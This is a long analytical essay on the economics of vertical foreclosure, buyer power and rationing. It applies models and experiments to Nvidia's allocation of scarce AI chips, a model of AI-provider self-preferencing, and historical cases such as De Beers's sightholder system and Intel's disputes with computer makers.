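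The supplier could instead auction an exclusive contract. The winner would sell 5 units and the loser would buy 2 from the other source, making the price 5. Winning would be worth 25 and losing 4, so each buyer would bid up to the difference, 21. Exclusivity would add 1.5 to the supplier's revenue, compared with 4 when buyers had no other source.

In this case, a supplier that had merged with one buyer would still supply the other. It would sell that buyer the same 2 units itself, just below the other source's cost, and keep the 6 that would otherwise have gone to a competitor. The unmerged buyer's profit falls from 6.25 to 4 even though it never has to change supplier. Foreclosure by an integrated firm can therefore take the form of smaller quantities and worse terms as well as outright refusals.

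### The opportunism problem in the laboratory

Theory can't determine which beliefs buyers hold, so Martin, Normann and Snyder (2001), in *Vertical Foreclosure in Experimental Markets*, had people play the game. One participant played a supplier selling to two retailers. The supplier's offers were secret in one treatment and public in another, and in a third the supplier owned one of the retailers. The industry's maximum profit was 100, from selling 2 units, compared with 72 at the Cournot outcome of 4 units.

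With secret offers, suppliers offered an average of 3.64 units, close to the Cournot figure. Retailers accepted an average of 2.41 of these, and industry profit averaged 68.2. These averages come from *Communication in vertical markets* (Moellers, Normann and Snyder, 2017), which repeated the secret treatment and got almost the same numbers. Markets regularly reached the monopoly outcome when offers were public or the supplier owned a retailer. A supplier that owned one retailer also took more from the other than a supplier using public contracts did.

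The average of 2.41 units sold looks close to monopoly, but industry profit was lower than at the Cournot outcome because some markets sold too little and others too much. In the repeat, retailers turned down 30 percent of offers, which left some markets with too little to sell, while 29 percent of markets sold 4 units or more. Only 30 percent sold exactly 2. Opportunism therefore lowered industry profit through both overselling and refusals by retailers, some of whom presumably feared it.

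Moellers and colleagues then let the participants send messages before the offers. When the supplier could chat privately with each retailer, the average offer fell to 2.98 units. When all three shared one conversation, it fell to 2.41, and industry profit rose to 89.5. The retailers' combined profit roughly doubled, from 23.0 without messages to 47.1 in the shared conversation, while the supplier's fell from 45.3 to 42.5. Nvidia's public statements about its total supply give buyers less information than that shared conversation did, because they don't reveal what it has promised each customer.

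These experiments are good evidence that the opportunism problem also arises outside the mathematical models. They are weaker evidence about Nvidia, because suppliers in the laboratory could offer each retailer up to 10 units and never ran short.

### When supply is capped

Suppose the supplier in the example can make only 5 units. If it sells all 5 to one buyer, the price is 7 and revenue is 35. Both stay the same if it sells 3 to one buyer and 2 to another, or 1 to each of five. Because the supplier can't make a sixth unit to sell secretly, it is no longer tempted to oversell and has no reason to offer exclusivity. The model therefore no longer determines which buyers it should supply.

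Hart and Tirole reach the same result in a version of their theory they call "scarce supplies". When total capacity is no greater than the monopoly output, every unit has a fixed value and suppliers gain nothing by holding output back. A supplier might still merge with a buyer to keep the share of that value other buyers would have bargained for. Consumers would lose nothing at first, because the same number of units would reach the market. They could lose later if the excluded buyer left the market and a competing supplier that lost its customer then closed, reducing total capacity.

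This holds only if the cap is tight. With 7 units available, two buyers would sell all of them for a total of 35, while an exclusive buyer would hold one back and earn 36. With 8 or more units available, a supplier with two buyers again earns 32.

A shortage can occur even when the cap is too loose. If the supplier had 7 units and posted a price of 1, two buyers would want about 7.3 between them, so there would be a shortage even though 7 exceeds the monopoly output. The shortage of Nvidia's chips is therefore not enough on its own to show that the AI industry has fewer of them than would maximise its profit. Nvidia's very large orders for parts don't show this either, because a supplier caught in the opportunism problem would also keep expanding.

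Buyers must also believe that supply is capped. Rey and Tirole say that a tight capacity limit protects buyers when they can observe it. Nvidia's limits are fairly visible because outsiders closely follow TSMC and the memory makers.

But a cap on this year's chips does little to limit next year's supply. Rey and Tirole compare the opportunism problem to one that the economist Ronald Coase described, in which the maker of a durable good competes with its own earlier sales. A neocloud that buys chips today will have to rent them out in competition with those Nvidia delivers later, and Nvidia is planning for rapid growth. Such a buyer has to fear a fall in rents like the recent one. Nvidia's backstops may reassure the buyer somewhat, since Nvidia would have to cover part of the cost if it sold so many chips that a guaranteed site had no tenants. Nvidia has not given this as its reason for offering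 them.

The capped example also assumes that buyers are identical. If B had costs of 1 a unit and A had none, 5 units would be worth 35 to A and 30 to B, so the supplier would sell everything to A. If the labs' products differed, the supplier would have a reason to supply several labs, because some customers would pay more for one lab's model than for another's. The example also leaves out repeated dealing, bargaining and the possibility that buyers design their own chips, any of which could give a supplier a reason to care who gets the 5 units.

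Finally, the supplier in the example collects everything its buyers earn, whereas Nvidia's buyers keep some of their earnings because Nvidia sets a price below what many of them would pay. If Nvidia charges every customer the same price and can sell all its chips, its revenue this quarter doesn't depend on how it divides them.

### Owning a buyer, or part of one

A different theory of foreclosure applies when the supplier has competitors. Ordover, Saloner and Salop (1990), in *Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure*, showed that a merger between such a supplier and one of its customers can harm competition. If one of two equally good suppliers merges with one of two downstream firms and stops selling to the other, the unmerged firm depends on the remaining supplier, which raises its price. The unmerged firm's costs go up, so it has to charge its customers more, and some of them move to the merged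 company. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. American regulators had a similar fear about Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm.

*Vertical Mergers and Market Foreclosure* (Comanor and Rey, 2004) distinguishes raising rivals' costs from the opportunism story, in which a merger lets a monopolist make fuller use of power it already has. The two explanations require different evidence. Raising rivals' costs requires the merged supplier to stay out of a market where it could profit by undercutting the other supplier once that supplier has raised its price. Rey and Tirole point out that Ordover and colleagues assume that the merged firm can commit to limiting its sales and that the other supplier charges only by the unit.

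People may behave as if the commitment were possible even when it isn't. In an experiment, Normann (2011) found that markets with a merged firm were significantly less competitive than markets where all the firms were separate, which standard equilibrium theory does not predict. The results did fit a model in which players make mistakes, but make costly ones less often.

Evidence from real mergers is mixed. Among the studies that Rey and Tirole review, one found that American cable operators which owned channels excluded rival channels. Another found that the share price of Guinness, which owned no pubs, rose when British authorities moved against brewers that did. A third concluded that railways, which bought large amounts of steel, gained when US Steel took control of a huge reserve of iron ore in the 1900s, though that finding is disputed.

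Both kinds of merger give the supplier a downstream business that profits when its rivals do badly. If a supplier that owns no lab raises one lab's costs, the other labs may gain, but the supplier mostly loses sales.

A minority stake in A would restrain the supplier only partly. In the example, when the supplier broke its plan and sold B 4.5 units, it gained 2.25 and A lost 4.5. If the supplier had owned 10 percent of A, its share of that loss would have been 0.45, so breaking the plan would still have been profitable. Even with a 40 percent stake, about what Pepsi kept in its largest bottler after selling off the rest in 1999 (Spiegel 2013), its share would have been only 1.8. A larger stake restrains the supplier more, but only full ownership removes the incentive to sell B a little extra.

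Nvidia also holds shares in several competing labs, so if it favoured one, gains on that lab's shares would offset some of its losses on the others. Its guarantees are a better reason for concern than its shares. Most of them relate to construction for OpenAI, and Nvidia might have to pay a large amount if OpenAI ran short of money. This gives Nvidia a reason to keep supplying OpenAI that doesn't depend on OpenAI's profits, and the standard models of foreclosure don't include it.

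### A model of foreclosure in AI inference

The same theory fits some AI companies better than it fits Nvidia. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) models a company that rents out access to an AI model while selling an application that competes with its customers' products. The company can hurt those rivals without changing its prices, by making their service slower or less reliable or by limiting how much text they can submit at once. If it also runs an assistant that chooses between applications, it can send users to its own application.

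In Besanson's model the provider gives its own application better service than its rivals get when

α · m · s₀ · (1 − s₀ + s) > p · ρ · η / q.

The left side is what the provider gains by winning customers. It depends on how much an application's quality depends on the underlying model (α), the provider's profit margin on its own application (m), that application's market share (s₀) and each rival's share (s). The right side is the access revenue the provider loses when poor service drives rivals away. It depends on the price of access (p), the probability that a rival enters the market (ρ), how strongly entry responds to quality (η) and the quality that rivals receive (q). The quality gap between the provider's application and its rivals' widens with α and m and narrows as access revenue becomes more important. Some of the gap may come from extra effort on the provider's own application,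 so a gap alone doesn't prove that the provider made its rivals' service worse.

The model's main addition to the older theory is this attention to quality, which is harder for outsiders to check than prices or deliveries. Besanson also considers providers that keep their most capable model for selected partners. The example is Anthropic, which in April 2026 released Claude Opus 4.7 generally but restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. A lab can restrict a model for safety reasons, so the restriction alone doesn't reveal the lab's motive.

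Using rough inputs for four companies, Besanson finds that the conditions for foreclosure are strongest at Google and OpenAI. Anthropic's risk is higher in coding, where its Claude Code product competes with tools that other companies build on Anthropic's models. These comparisons depend on chosen assumptions and are not measurements. The model also includes only one provider, whereas real developers can often switch between several.

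This model describes what a lab might do, once Nvidia has delivered its chips, to the companies that build on the lab's models. It does not extend to chip makers, because a supplier with no application of its own has a market share s₀ of zero. The left side of the condition is then also zero, and worse service would only reduce the supplier's revenue.

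## Why might a supplier spread scarce output at a fixed price?

In the simple model of foreclosure, a supplier whose output is tightly capped has no reason to prefer one buyer to five. Nvidia nevertheless sells to many companies, supports some of them financially, and sets a price at which they want more chips than it has. A motive for selling to many buyers may not explain why Nvidia doesn't auction its chips, because a supplier can spread its output without fixing the price, or fix the price without spreading its output. It could auction to many buyers, as governments do with radio spectrum, or post a fixed price and fill one customer's order before anybody else's.

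### What a supplier loses when a buyer walks away

One reason a supplier might spread scarce output among many buyers is to limit buyer power, which is a buyer's ability to win better terms because the supplier would lose a lot if that buyer left. In Inderst's talk *The Economics of Buyer Power*, the two sides bargain over the profit they can make together beyond what each could get elsewhere. A supplier with fixed capacity can sell more to its other customers if it loses one buyer, and the more it would earn by doing so, the less that buyer can demand.

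Suppose a supplier has 100 chips, each worth 10 to any buyer. If there are five buyers who could each use 40 chips, one can leave and the other four could still use 160, so the supplier sells everything. If there are only two buyers, who could each use 50, either can leave half the chips unsold by walking away. The supplier and that buyer are then bargaining over 500 that neither can earn without the other. If they split it evenly, the price is 5 a chip, whereas a supplier with five buyers can hold out for close to 10.

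Buyers can also gain power by bargaining together. If two of the five buyers do so, they gain nothing, because the other three could use 120 chips, more than the 100 available. But if three leave together, the other two can use only 80, leaving 20 chips worth 200 unused. *The Role Of Firm Size In Bilateral Bargaining* (Chipty and Snyder, 1999) gives the general rule that merging helps buyers if the supplier's surplus function is concave, meaning that each extra buyer adds less value than the one before, and hurts them if it is convex. In the example, total value is 400 with one buyer, 800 with two and 1,000 with three or more, which is concave because the chips run out. Chipty and Snyder estimated that the function was convex in cable television, so a merger would have weakened the operators' bargaining position.

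*Buyer Power and Supplier Incentives* (Inderst and Wey, 2007) finds that large buyers weaken a supplier's fallback when its capacity is limited or its unit costs rise with output. An experiment with people as buyers and sellers, *Do buyer-size discounts depend on the curvature of the surplus function?*, supports the second condition. Large buyers bid 12 percent less per unit than small ones when unit costs rose with output, but the bids were virtually the same when unit costs were constant or falling. Earlier studies of real industries, however, found large-buyer discounts only where suppliers competed, not where one had a monopoly. If that holds for chips, the hyperscalers' power over Nvidia comes more from TPUs and Trainium than from the size of their orders.

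A large buyer also has more to lose if negotiations fail. Amazon, for example, would have great trouble finding another 2 million GPUs if its order with Nvidia fell through. In Inderst and Montez's model (*Buyer power and mutual dependency in a model of negotiations*), a large buyer pays more per unit than a small one if buyers in general have a weak enough bargaining position.

During a shortage, most of Nvidia's customers have little power of this kind. Nvidia's August forecast implied that about 15 percent of demand would go unmet, so a customer responsible for less than that could cancel all its orders and Nvidia would still sell every chip. A much larger customer, or several acting together, could leave Nvidia with unsold chips.

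The threat grows if supply catches up with demand. In the example, a supplier that expands from 100 chips to 200 loses 40 sales if one of its five buyers leaves. Dylan Patel made a similar argument in an interview with Sequoia Capital, saying that Nvidia gets the same price today from Crusoe, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon, but that TPUs and Trainium will be weaker in five years if Crusoe and CoreWeave survive.

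The number of buyers can overstate how well spreading sales protects Nvidia, because some neoclouds depend on hyperscalers that also buy from Nvidia directly. If Microsoft, CoreWeave's main customer in 2024, had stopped renting and bought fewer chips itself, CoreWeave would have needed fewer new chips too, and Nvidia would have lost sales to both. A neocloud improves Nvidia's fallback only to the extent that it has customers other than the hyperscalers.

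### Buyers that can make their own chips

A hyperscaler can also threaten to make its own chips, which is a form of backward integration. *The Welfare Effects of Third-Degree Price Discrimination* (Katz, 1987) models a monopolist whose customers differ in their ability to make the input themselves. Designing a chip costs roughly the same however many the company then makes, so this alternative is more valuable to a large buyer, as *How Strong Buyers Spur Upstream Innovation* (Inderst and Wey, 2005) explains, building on Katz.

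As an example with invented numbers, suppose that designing an accelerator costs $3 billion, making each one costs another $15,000, and Nvidia charges $40,000 for an equally good chip. A buyer that needs a million chips could make its own for $18,000 each, including the design, while a buyer that needs 100,000 would spend $45,000 each. If ten of the smaller buyers replaced the larger one, none of them could save money by leaving Nvidia.

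If Nvidia has to charge everyone the same price, it can keep the large buyer only by cutting that price to $18,000. Small buyers then get the lower price too, even though they could never threaten to leave themselves. Katz found that letting a monopolist charge different prices can, under reasonable assumptions, raise the price for every buyer. A single price could also help explain the shortage, because a price low enough to keep hyperscalers from leaving may be far below what smaller customers would pay, so those customers want more chips than Nvidia has.

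But giving large buyers fewer chips can backfire by pushing them to make their own. A hyperscaler that orders a million and receives 600,000 has to find the other 400,000 elsewhere. At that volume, its own design costs $22,500 a chip, still far below Nvidia's price. Google and Amazon have already paid for several generations of designs, so they need to compare Nvidia's price only with the cost of making more chips and improving the next generation.

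Huang disputes the saving from custom chips. He told Dwarkesh Patel that their suppliers earn margins of about 65 percent, compared with Nvidia's 70. If both chips cost $30 to make, the custom one would sell for about $86 and Nvidia's for $100. That 14 percent saving disappears if the custom chip performs 14 percent worse. His argument is reasonable for a company that pays an outside firm such as Broadcom to do most of the design, but a buyer that does more of the work itself keeps more of the margin.

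The closest formal match to the story that Nvidia props up neoclouds is a model by Inderst and Shaffer (2011), in *Wholesale Price Determination Under the Threat of Demand-Side Substitution*. Their supplier charges each buyer a fixed fee and a price per unit, which everyone can see. A buyer that dislikes the offer can get the input elsewhere at a higher cost. The supplier's profit is

Π = Ω(k) − Σ πₙ(k̂ₙ).

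Here Ω(k) is the profit of the whole industry when the buyers have unit costs k, and πₙ(k̂ₙ) is what buyer n would earn if it alone switched to the other source. The supplier keeps all of the industry's profit except what each buyer could earn by leaving. It can reduce that amount by supplying a buyer's rivals more cheaply, because a buyer that left would then face tougher competition. This weakens strong buyers the most, since they have the most sales to lose, so the supplier has a reason to help the weak ones.

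In a small example, two buyers of an input sell competing products. Each one's sales equal 12 minus its own price plus half its rival's price. The stronger buyer has no costs besides the input, the weaker one has other costs of 2 a unit, and the supplier has no costs. The table shows the supplier's best unit prices when buyers have no alternative and when they could buy the input elsewhere for 3.

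| | No alternative | Alternative at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Unit price for the stronger buyer | 5.50 | 1.92 |
| Unit price for the weaker buyer | 6.00 | 1.77 |
| Stronger buyer's share of units sold | 57% | 54% |

The supplier charges the weaker buyer more per unit than the stronger one when neither has an alternative, but less when both do, which makes their sales more equal. Inderst and Shaffer prove that the weaker buyer gets the lower unit price in the second case whenever demand is linear, as it is here. They also cite a British groceries inquiry, which found that seemingly less competitive retailers sometimes received better terms. Makers of branded goods told the inquiry that they sometimes offered small shops discounted package sizes that large chains couldn't buy.

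The model relies on price discounts, however, and Nvidia apparently charges neoclouds and hyperscalers the same. It also assumes that the supplier can make as many units as buyers want. Financial help could substitute for the discount, since Nvidia's guarantees make it cheaper for a neocloud to borrow. But the guarantees lower the cost of building, and in the model a neocloud competes harder only if each extra chip costs it less.

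### The value of many developers

Nvidia may also want many users because they make its software more valuable. Huang calls the CUDA ecosystem Nvidia's "great treasure". Programmers want their code to run on as many machines as possible, so they write for the most common chip, and their code gives the next customer a reason to buy the same chip. Huang told Dwarkesh Patel that several hundred million Nvidia GPUs are now in use, in every cloud, and that a young AI company can safely build on them before it knows where it will rent.

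On this account, the strength of Nvidia's platform depends on who uses its chips as well as how many it sells. A frontier lab writes much of its own low-level software and keeps it private, while small teams mostly use shared open-source tools, find faults in them and publish improvements. A thousand chips spread across fifty start-ups may therefore improve the platform more than a thousand added to one lab's cluster.

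In the Sequoia Capital interview, however, Dylan Patel said that AI models are now good enough at programming to remove part of CUDA's advantage. He thinks more of Nvidia's remaining advantage comes from openly available models, whose designers choose the sizes of the models' internal parts to suit a particular chip. The Chinese lab DeepSeek designed its V3 model for Nvidia's Hopper chips, and V3 runs badly on TPUs even though TPUs are excellent for other models. A company that wants to use such a model has a good reason to rent Nvidia's chips even if it writes no CUDA code.

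Selling to hyperscalers also serves the platform motive, because they rent to small developers too. When Dwarkesh Patel put the five biggest hyperscalers' share of Nvidia's revenue at 60 percent, Huang replied that most of those chips serve outside customers. But Amazon and Google, unlike a neocloud that has only Nvidia chips, can steer tenants towards their own. Nvidia therefore has more to gain from an extra developer on CoreWeave than from one on Amazon, though how much more depends on how often hyperscalers get tenants to switch.

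### How a fixed price encourages buyers to build

None of these motives explains why Nvidia doesn't auction its chips, even though it gives up a lot of money by not doing so. Dylan Patel said that GPU capacity used to rent for $12 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt per year, and that Google then agreed to pay SpaceX about twice that. When rents double after a sale, the gain goes to the company that bought the chips at Nvidia's fixed price.

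*An Equilibrium Theory of Rationing* (Gilbert and Klemperer, 2000) explains why a supplier might ration scarce output at a fixed price. Suppose customers have to spend money they can't recover before they can use the product. A price that exactly clears the market leaves the least eager customer with almost nothing, so that customer never makes the investment. A lower price with rationing leaves that customer a profit, and the supplier may gain more from the extra customer than it loses on the price.

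Data centres are investments of this kind. In a simplified example, the supplier again has 100 chips. A strong buyer already has a building with room for 60, and each chip is worth 12 to it. A weaker buyer could use 60 chips worth 10 each, but first has to spend 100 on a building. If it stays out, the supplier sells 60 chips at 12 and collects 720. If both had buildings, the market-clearing price would be 10. The weaker buyer doesn't build because it foresees that, at this price, it would earn nothing on the chips and lose the 100 it spent on the building.

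The supplier can do better with a lower fixed price. The table shows the highest price at which the weaker buyer still recovers the cost of its building.

| Policy | Chips to the stronger buyer | Chips to the weaker buyer | Price | Supplier's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply only the stronger buyer | 60 | 0 | 12.00 | 720 |
| Fill the stronger buyer's order first | 60 | 40 | 7.50 | 750 |
| Divide the chips equally | 50 | 50 | 8.00 | 800 |
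| Fill the weaker buyer's order first | 40 | 60 | 8.33 | 833 |

Equal division loses some value, because 10 chips go to a buyer that values them at 10 instead of one that values them at 12. The supplier still prefers it to filling the stronger buyer's order first. The more chips the weaker buyer gets, the less profit it needs on each, so the supplier can charge a higher price. The supplier earns the most by filling the weaker buyer's order first. Of the motives here, only this one would explain both the fixed price and the generosity to weaker customers.

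The theory assumes that the supplier can't pay for its customers to build. If it could, it would charge the market-clearing price of 10, sell all 100 chips for 1,000, pay 100 for the weaker buyer to build and keep 900, which is more than any policy in the table earns. Nvidia increasingly helps customers build, through guarantees and investments. The more it does this, the less it needs a low price to attract new customers, and the less well the theory explains its pricing.

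### Why buyers would believe the promise

The fixed price also works only if buyers trust the supplier to keep it. Once the weaker buyer has built, the supplier can raise the price from 8 to 10 and collect 1,000, leaving the buyer with a loss of 100. In *Second-Sourcing as a Commitment*, Joseph Farrell and Nancy Gallini (1988) showed that a monopolist may invite a competitor into its market to solve this problem. Customers who must invest before they learn the later price will hold back if they expect the monopolist to exploit them. If the monopolist licenses its design to a second producer, competition will keep the later price down, and customers can invest safely.

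Nvidia hasn't licensed its accelerators to a competing producer in this way. The presence of AMD and Google reassures its customers somewhat, but Nvidia didn't bring them into the market. By supporting many cloud companies, Nvidia gives similar reassurance to customers who rent its chips. A lab that builds its software around those chips can rent them from dozens of companies, so no single cloud can easily exploit it, though the lab is still exposed to a rise in Nvidia's own prices.

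In Gilbert and Klemperer's theory, the supplier's promise must cover the whole life of the customer's investment. Nvidia offers mainly its reputation for honouring quotations, and customers may spend a large part of the money on land and power before they receive one. The price rise planned for early 2027 will affect companies that have already started building.

Nvidia may still hold back on price because it expects to deal with the same customers again. A supplier that charges as much as it can in a shortage gives customers a reason to leave when the shortage ends. Huang described Nvidia's own relationship with TSMC as nearly 30 years of trust without a legal contract, in which Nvidia sometimes got the better deal and sometimes the worse. Repeated dealing would explain restraint on price, but it doesn't favour small buyers over large ones.

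A simpler explanation is that price alone is a poor way to allocate complicated goods. Dennis Carlton argued this in *The Theory of Allocation and Its Implications for Marketing and Industrial Structure* (1991), on the grounds that running a market that always clears is costly and a seller often knows its customers well enough to decide sensibly who should get the goods. An auction might send a rack to a bidder whose building is unfinished. Nvidia avoids this by considering whether a customer's site is ready, though an auction could also require bidders to prove this. Carlton's argument explains why Nvidia considers more than price, but not why it leaves so much of the gain from scarcity to its customers.

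### Inflated orders

Under rationing, unlike in an auction, buyers who expect to receive only part of their order may ask for more than they need. *Information Distortion in a Supply Chain* (Hau Lee, V. Padmanabhan and Seungjin Whang, 1997) identifies this as one of four reasons why orders vary more than sales to final customers. The supplier sees huge demand during a shortage, and when the shortage ends, buyers cancel the orders they never needed.

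Suppose two buyers each need 70 of the supplier's 100 chips. If the supplier divides the chips in proportion to orders and both buyers order what they need, each gets 50. If one orders 140 while the other orders 70, the first gets about 67 and the second about 33. Both have this incentive to inflate their orders, so both may order 140. Each then still gets 50, but the supplier sees orders for 280 chips when the buyers need only 140.

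Equal sharing removes the incentive to inflate orders. Each buyer can have up to 50, and anything it doesn't want goes to the other. A buyer that orders 140 still gets 50. Gérard Cachon and Martin Lariviere's *Capacity Choice and Allocation* (1999) shows that no allocation rule that makes buyers order truthfully also maximises their combined profit. A rule that buyers can manipulate may also lead the supplier to build more capacity.

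Equal sharing, which gives buyers no reason to lie about their needs, also favours small buyers. Suppose a supplier has 100 chips, one buyer needs 90 and two others need 30 each. Proportional sharing gives them 60, 20 and 20. Equal sharing gives the two small buyers all 30 they asked for and the large one the remaining 40. An outsider might conclude that the supplier was trying to weaken its largest customer, even if it chose equal sharing only to prevent lying.

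A strict queue like the one Huang describes gives buyers a reason to order before they are sure of their needs, since ordering early moves them forward but asking for 140 chips doesn't. Ordering early is less risky for a cloud company, which can rent out chips it doesn't need. Deposits and penalties for cancelling would discourage speculative orders. Lee and colleagues suggested dividing supply according to past sales, which buyers can't inflate so easily, but if Nvidia did this, it would favour hyperscalers over new companies.

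Purchase orders are better evidence of demand than forecasts, which customers can exaggerate with little consequence. In August, Nvidia estimated that its sales would double if it had enough supply, but it based that estimate on customers' forecasts, so some of the shortage it described may not exist. Start-ups are now trying to sublet servers, which shows that at least some buyers reserved more computing power than they could use.

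### How well the motives fit Nvidia

Several of these motives predict the same thing, a wide spread of customers. They differ more in what would count against them.

| Motive | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Limiting buyer power | Support for clouds with their own tenants | Support for clouds that mainly serve hyperscalers |
| Discouraging customers' own chips | Better terms for buyers that could leave, or for their rivals | Help for a chip-designing buyer with no conditions attached |
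| Spreading the software platform | Chips for many small developers | Priority for a few labs with private software |
| Encouraging buyers to build | Prices that buyers can rely on before they invest | Price rises after they have invested |
| Preventing inflated orders | Limits on large orders, or penalties for cancelling | Sharing in proportion to orders |
| Factory scheduling | Delivery by order date and readiness | Later orders overtaking those of customers that were ready |

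The first explanation to consider is factory scheduling, because it requires no strategy by Nvidia. Dylan Patel gave some reasons why neoclouds may have been ready for chips sooner. He said that the specialised network cards Amazon used in its ordinary cloud business slowed AI work, and that Microsoft turned to neoclouds when its own building teams couldn't keep up. At a company such as Crusoe, employees with large shareholdings could get rich by finishing a data centre early, which few people at a hyperscaler could. These factors would bring neoclouds more chips even if Nvidia favoured no one.

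While arguing with Dwarkesh Patel about exports to China, Huang said that Nvidia makes sure American labs are the first to hear about new products and "have the first chance to buy", which fits badly with such a queue. He may have meant only that they come before foreign buyers. Even so, a company that hears about a product first can order it first, so Nvidia could favour some customers by telling them about products earlier, while still filling orders in the sequence it receives them.

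Scheduling explains Nvidia's financing even less well. A company that already has more orders than it can fill doesn't need to guarantee a neocloud's revenue to sell this year's chips. Nvidia must be thinking about later years, when supply may have caught up and it will want customers that don't depend on hyperscalers. Both the buyer-power and platform motives fit this, and it is hard to tell them apart from Nvidia's public conduct. For example, Nvidia structures its guarantees so that neoclouds can rent to many small tenants instead of one large one, which serves both motives.

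Nvidia's support for OpenAI needs a different explanation. Guaranteeing up to $105 billion for OpenAI's construction makes Nvidia more dependent on a large buyer that writes much of its own software and has designed its own chip. Axios pointed out that Nvidia is helping such customers grow large enough to replace its chips in more of their work. On the invented numbers above, every extra chip that OpenAI needs lowers the unit cost of OpenAI's own design. Katz's theory can still explain the deal if the financing works like a discount for a customer that might leave, and the Ohio campus does come with the condition that it host only Nvidia's computing systems. Nvidia had a good reason to offer such a discount, because it had lost Anthropic's early business to investors with their own chips.

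"Spreading" therefore describes Nvidia's treatment of neoclouds better than its treatment of labs. The most plausible account is that scheduling largely determines which neoclouds get chips this quarter, while Nvidia's desire for independent customers explains which ones get financial help. The evidence that Nvidia deliberately biases deliveries is much weaker.

The recent fall in rents may make the motives easier to tell apart. If Nvidia favors neoclouds in order to manage a queue or discourage inflated orders, it should stop once chips are plentiful. A supplier worried about buyer power would keep favoring them, because hyperscalers threaten Nvidia most when it has chips left over. Its guarantees to neoclouds would also start to cost it money at that point.

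## What happened when earlier dominant suppliers rationed their customers?

Nvidia's motives are hard to tell apart because its order book is private. Some earlier suppliers are better documented because regulators, courts and historians examined their files or questioned their customers. De Beers rationed diamonds for most of a century, and TSMC had to divide its capacity among customers during the 2020–22 chip shortage. Intel mainly withheld information and money from computer makers, and the arms makers of pre-1914 Europe wanted more orders than they had, so neither is a pure case of rationing. But Intel is the closest precedent for the claim that Nvidia punishes disloyal customers, and the arms makers are the closest precedent for the fear that selling to every rival speeds up a race.

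### De Beers and its sightholders

De Beers took over the diamond mines around Kimberley in South Africa in 1888. For most of the twentieth century it handled 75 to 80 percent of the world's sales of rough (uncut) diamonds, according to *Rough Diamond Auctions* (2014), a history of how producers sell the stones. Its own mines accounted for only about 45 percent of production by value through the 1980s. It bought most of the rest from other producers, above all the Soviet Union, and these purchases kept them from competing with it.

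De Beers held ten sales a year, called sights, for selected clients called sightholders. It offered each sightholder boxes of stones at a set price, to take or leave. Sightholders had to pay at once and usually accept some stones they had no use for, which they sold on to other firms. Few refused, because De Beers could stop inviting them. De Beers raised prices when the market allowed but never cut them, and when demand was weak it stockpiled diamonds or made the mines produce less.

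De Beers sold through a small group of approved firms to keep prices stable. Solly Joel, the director who thought of this, believed that prices would hold only if those firms didn't compete with one another. But in the mid-1960s De Beers set up a subsidiary, Diamdel, to supply manufacturers too small to become sightholders.

Sightholders put up with the terms because De Beers usually sold them stones below the market price. When it began to auction some diamonds in 2008, the first sale brought prices 12 to 18 percent above those for similar goods at the sights. The usual discount may have been smaller, since the bidders expected prices to rise sharply. Any discount gave De Beers a hold over its customers, because a firm that lost its place also lost the discount. A buyer that pays the full market price has much less to fear from being dropped. This gives a supplier a reason to price below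 the market that is separate from encouraging customers to build.

De Beers's system weakened when other producers left it. Russian officials let millions of carats onto the market in the 1990s, Australia's Argyle mine began selling its own diamonds in 1996, and new Canadian mines soon sold most or all of their output independently. De Beers's share fell to 65 percent by value in 2003 and about 40 percent in 2012.

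Fixed prices also worked badly in a slump. In early 2009 De Beers's sights brought in $135 million to $150 million each, compared with $750 million a year earlier, and the company had to borrow $500 million from its shareholders. BHP, a mining company that had switched to auctions, sold everything it mined, though its prices fell by 35 to 45 percent in a month. De Beers then let sightholders defer purchases. TechCentral reported that in a later downturn some of De Beers's prices were above the going rate and customers had to resell at a loss.

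### What European regulators did about De Beers

In 2001 De Beers wrote down its criteria for choosing sightholders in a scheme called Supplier of Choice and asked the European Commission to clear it. The Commission objected that the criteria, the confidential information De Beers wanted and the promises it required would let De Beers control how its customers did business, according to the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court (Eighth Chamber)* (2013). De Beers revised the scheme and agreed to an ombudsman, whose appointment the Commission had to approve. The ombudsman could examine how De Beers chose and dropped sightholders and how it planned to supply them over the next six months. The ombudsman's recommendations were binding unless one side went to arbitration or court.

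The Commission closed the case in January 2003 but warned that it would watch whether traders outside the scheme could still get enough diamonds. A Belgian association of diamond dealers complained in 2005 that they couldn't. The Commission rejected the complaint twice, the second time because more than $7 billion of rough diamonds a year, over half the world's sales, were available outside De Beers's control. Law360's *Diamond Dealers Can't Force De Beers EU Antitrust Probe* reported that the dealers went to court and lost. Jayam, a diamond firm, also lost a case against De Beers's selling arm. JCK, a jewellery trade magazine, reported the judge's view that the scheme would have needed different wording to rule out any influence from a buyer's past purchases, so the written criteria had left De Beers plenty of discretion.

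The Commission did more about De Beers's purchases than about its sales. In 2006 it bound De Beers to a promise to stop buying diamonds from Alrosa, the Russian producer, starting in 2009. A lower court annulled that decision, but the European Court of Justice (2010) restored it. Alrosa then sold diamonds elsewhere, which gave dealers another source and weakened the case for policing who became a sightholder.

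### Intel and the computer makers

In the mid-1990s Intel took about 80 percent of the world's revenue from general-purpose microprocessors, the main chips in computers. It gave computer makers technical details and sample chips months before a launch so they could have machines ready. In June 1998 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Intel had cut three customers off from this information because of patent disputes (*In the Matter of Intel Corporation*, 1998).

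One of the three, Digital Equipment Corporation, bought about $250 million of Intel's chips a year and competed with Intel by making the Alpha, then widely considered the fastest general-purpose processor. After Digital sued Intel in May 1997 for infringing ten patents, Intel demanded back the documents and prototypes it had given Digital and refused to provide more. The FTC also accused Intel of having a Digital employee publicly ejected from an industry meeting to make people doubt that Digital would keep getting Intel's chips. Another of the three, Intergraph, made graphics workstations and had refused to give Intel a free licence to its patents. According to the FTC, Intel then failed to warn Intergraph about a known bug in a chip it was buying.

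The third was Compaq, the world's largest maker of personal computers and Intel's biggest customer. It bought more than $2 billion of processors in 1997, about 8 percent of Intel's revenue, yet Intel cut off its access to technical information as well. The FTC did not allege that Intel stopped selling chips to Compaq. Withholding the information was enough pressure by itself, because a computer model might sell for only six months, and a maker that started designing late could miss much of that time. Compaq and Digital both agreed to license their technology to Intel.

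Intergraph won an injunction against Intel in April 1998, but an appeals court overturned it the next year, partly because the two companies did not compete in making processors. American law gives a customer limited help against a monopolist that refuses to deal with it, particularly when the two are not rivals.

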